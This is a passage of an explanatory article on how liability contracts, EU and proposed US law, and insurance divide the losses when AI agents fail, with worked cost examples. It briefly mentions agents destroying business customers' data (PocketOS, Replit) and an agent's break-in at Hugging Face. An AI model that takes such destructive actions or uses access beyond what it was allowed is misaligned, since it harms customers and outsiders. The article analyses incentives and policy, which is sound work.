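The word "rogue", used in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) and many other articles, adds to the confusion. A survey could apply it both to an agent that edited an extra file and to one that broke into another company. If 60% of companies reported a rogue agent, readers would need to know how the survey defined the term, how many agents each company ran and how much the incidents cost.

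METR has called for independent investigators to examine the causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, they would ask which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The answers would help show whether the agent had been given too much autonomy. To link an incident to commercial pressure, the investigators, like the assessors embedded at AI companies, would also need evidence of managers' deadlines and targets.

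### Contracts that limit the seller's loss

When an agent damages a customer's business, the contract usually determines how much the seller pays. Business software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Large customers may negotiate a higher cap, and courts in some places will not enforce a cap in cases of gross negligence.

Suppose a seller's liability is capped at the $2,400 a customer paid last year. If the agent causes a $10,000 loss, the seller owes at most 24% of it, and if the loss is $1 million, at most 0.24%. The earlier economic model treated the seller's share of the harm as fixed, but under a cap that share shrinks as accidents get worse. Apart from protecting its reputation, the seller has no more reason to prevent a $1 million loss than a $2,400 one.

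A liability cap leaves most of the loss with the buyer, who often chooses the agent's permissions and knows how valuable the data are. A buyer that understands the risk can keep human review or pay more for a safer agent, so a cap doesn't necessarily lead to agents getting autonomy too early. But the AI Agent Index found that few developers publish safety results for their agents, so buyers often lack the information to judge the risk.

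The buyer may also pass the loss on to its customers. A rental company that loses bookings has a contract with PocketOS rather than with Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. If that contract contains a similar cap, the rental company can recover only a little from PocketOS, which can itself recover only a little from its suppliers.

Bramwell (2026) warns in *Can You Get Your Money Back* that consumers have unclear legal protection when an agent shopping for them makes a costly mistake. A cardholder can dispute a thief's purchase as unauthorised, but that is harder to argue when the cardholder told the agent to buy something.

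### Where the law may shift the loss

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make sellers bear more of some losses. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability.

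Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in PocketOS's position could not. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for data they use professionally. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim for the cost of recovering them. A traveller whose only loss was the price of another rental car would not have a claim, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. The directive therefore gives sellers more reason to be careful with consumer agents than with the business agents that bring in much of their revenue.

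Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it had not agreed to any cap on OpenAI's liability for the break-in. It could in principle recover its whole loss, but under ordinary US negligence law it would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless and that this carelessness had caused the damage.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make such claims easier. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Developers would bear more of the harm in cases like Hugging Face's, but the bill would help customers less if their contracts limit what they can recover.

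### When insurance makes firms more careful

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentives the law creates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when each is likely. Insurance creates moral hazard, because a firm has less reason to avoid a loss that its insurer will pay for. Insurers can counteract this by inspecting safeguards, charging riskier firms more, making the firm pay part of each loss, or refusing cover. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

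In the earlier review example, an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, each failure costs $10,000, and a $2 review catches half of all failures. Assume the firm is liable for the whole loss. If its insurer charges the same premium with or without review, the firm saves $2 per task by dropping review. If the insurer charges $10 per task without review and $5 with it, the firm saves $3 per task by keeping review.

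Insurance cannot make up for weak liability in this example. If the firm is liable for only 30% of the loss, review reduces the insurer's expected payments by $1.50 per task, so even a perfectly informed insurer would offer a discount smaller than the $2 cost of review.

Mandatory insurance can help when a firm is liable for more than it could pay. In the earlier example, the owners of a firm close to insolvency gained by saving $2 million on review and accepting a 10% risk of a $30 million accident. If the law required full insurance, dropping review would add about $3 million to the premium, which is more than the owners would save.

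Trout expects insurance to help least with small risks and with accidents that harm a product's own customers, because customers can already punish a careless seller by leaving. The Replit and PocketOS accidents were of this kind. Insurance has more potential when a catastrophe hits outsiders, who don't have that option. The break-in at Hugging Face hit an outsider, though it was far from a catastrophe.

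But insurers usually exclude catastrophic risks, so Trout proposes that governments require the few leading AI developers to insure against them, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers own together. A developer would not be allowed to use an insurer that it alone owned, because nobody independent would then check its safeguards. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a professional interest in the idea, though the company did not fund the research.

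The article also gives reasons not to rely on insurers. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, encouraged firms to complete checklists instead of improving safety, or helped them hide information. Pricing is especially hard for a new technology with few past accidents, and the lack of usage totals to compare incidents against makes it harder still. Without an estimate of an agent's failure rate, an insurer cannot set an accurate discount for human review.

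Some insurers avoid the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording drafted by the data company Verisk to exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion may make a solvent firm more careful, because the firm pays for the damage itself. But if the firm cannot pay, its victims cannot recover the money from the insurer either.

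Anthropic has warned investors that insurers may lack the capacity to cover the largest accidents, and the company could not pay for all of them itself. If courts held it fully liable for an accident that caused $500 billion of damage, the $146.6 billion it had available at the end of September would cover less than 30% of the damage.

### A rough estimate of the share

Nobody has published the total losses from these incidents, so any estimate of who bears the harm has to rely on typical contracts and the law.

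| Type of failure | Likely share borne by the seller or developer |
|---|---|
| An agent destroys a business customer's data | A few per cent or less of a large loss |
| A defective agent destroys an individual's personal data in the EU | Potentially most of the recoverable loss, under the new directive |
| A developer's test damages another company | Almost none if the victim cannot prove fault, and up to all of it if it can |
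| A catastrophe costs more than the developer can pay | A share that shrinks as the damage grows |

Buyers that set their agents' permissions themselves usually pay a larger share of an incident's cost, particularly when the agent works only with their own data. Their share falls when the agent handles other people's bookings, money or records.

These low shares support the explanation that sellers offer autonomy too early because other people pay for most of the damage, an incentive that exists even without disappointing returns. But this does not explain why PocketOS, which had its whole business at stake, let an agent work on live systems. Like Boeing's managers, the company probably did not realise how much could go wrong.
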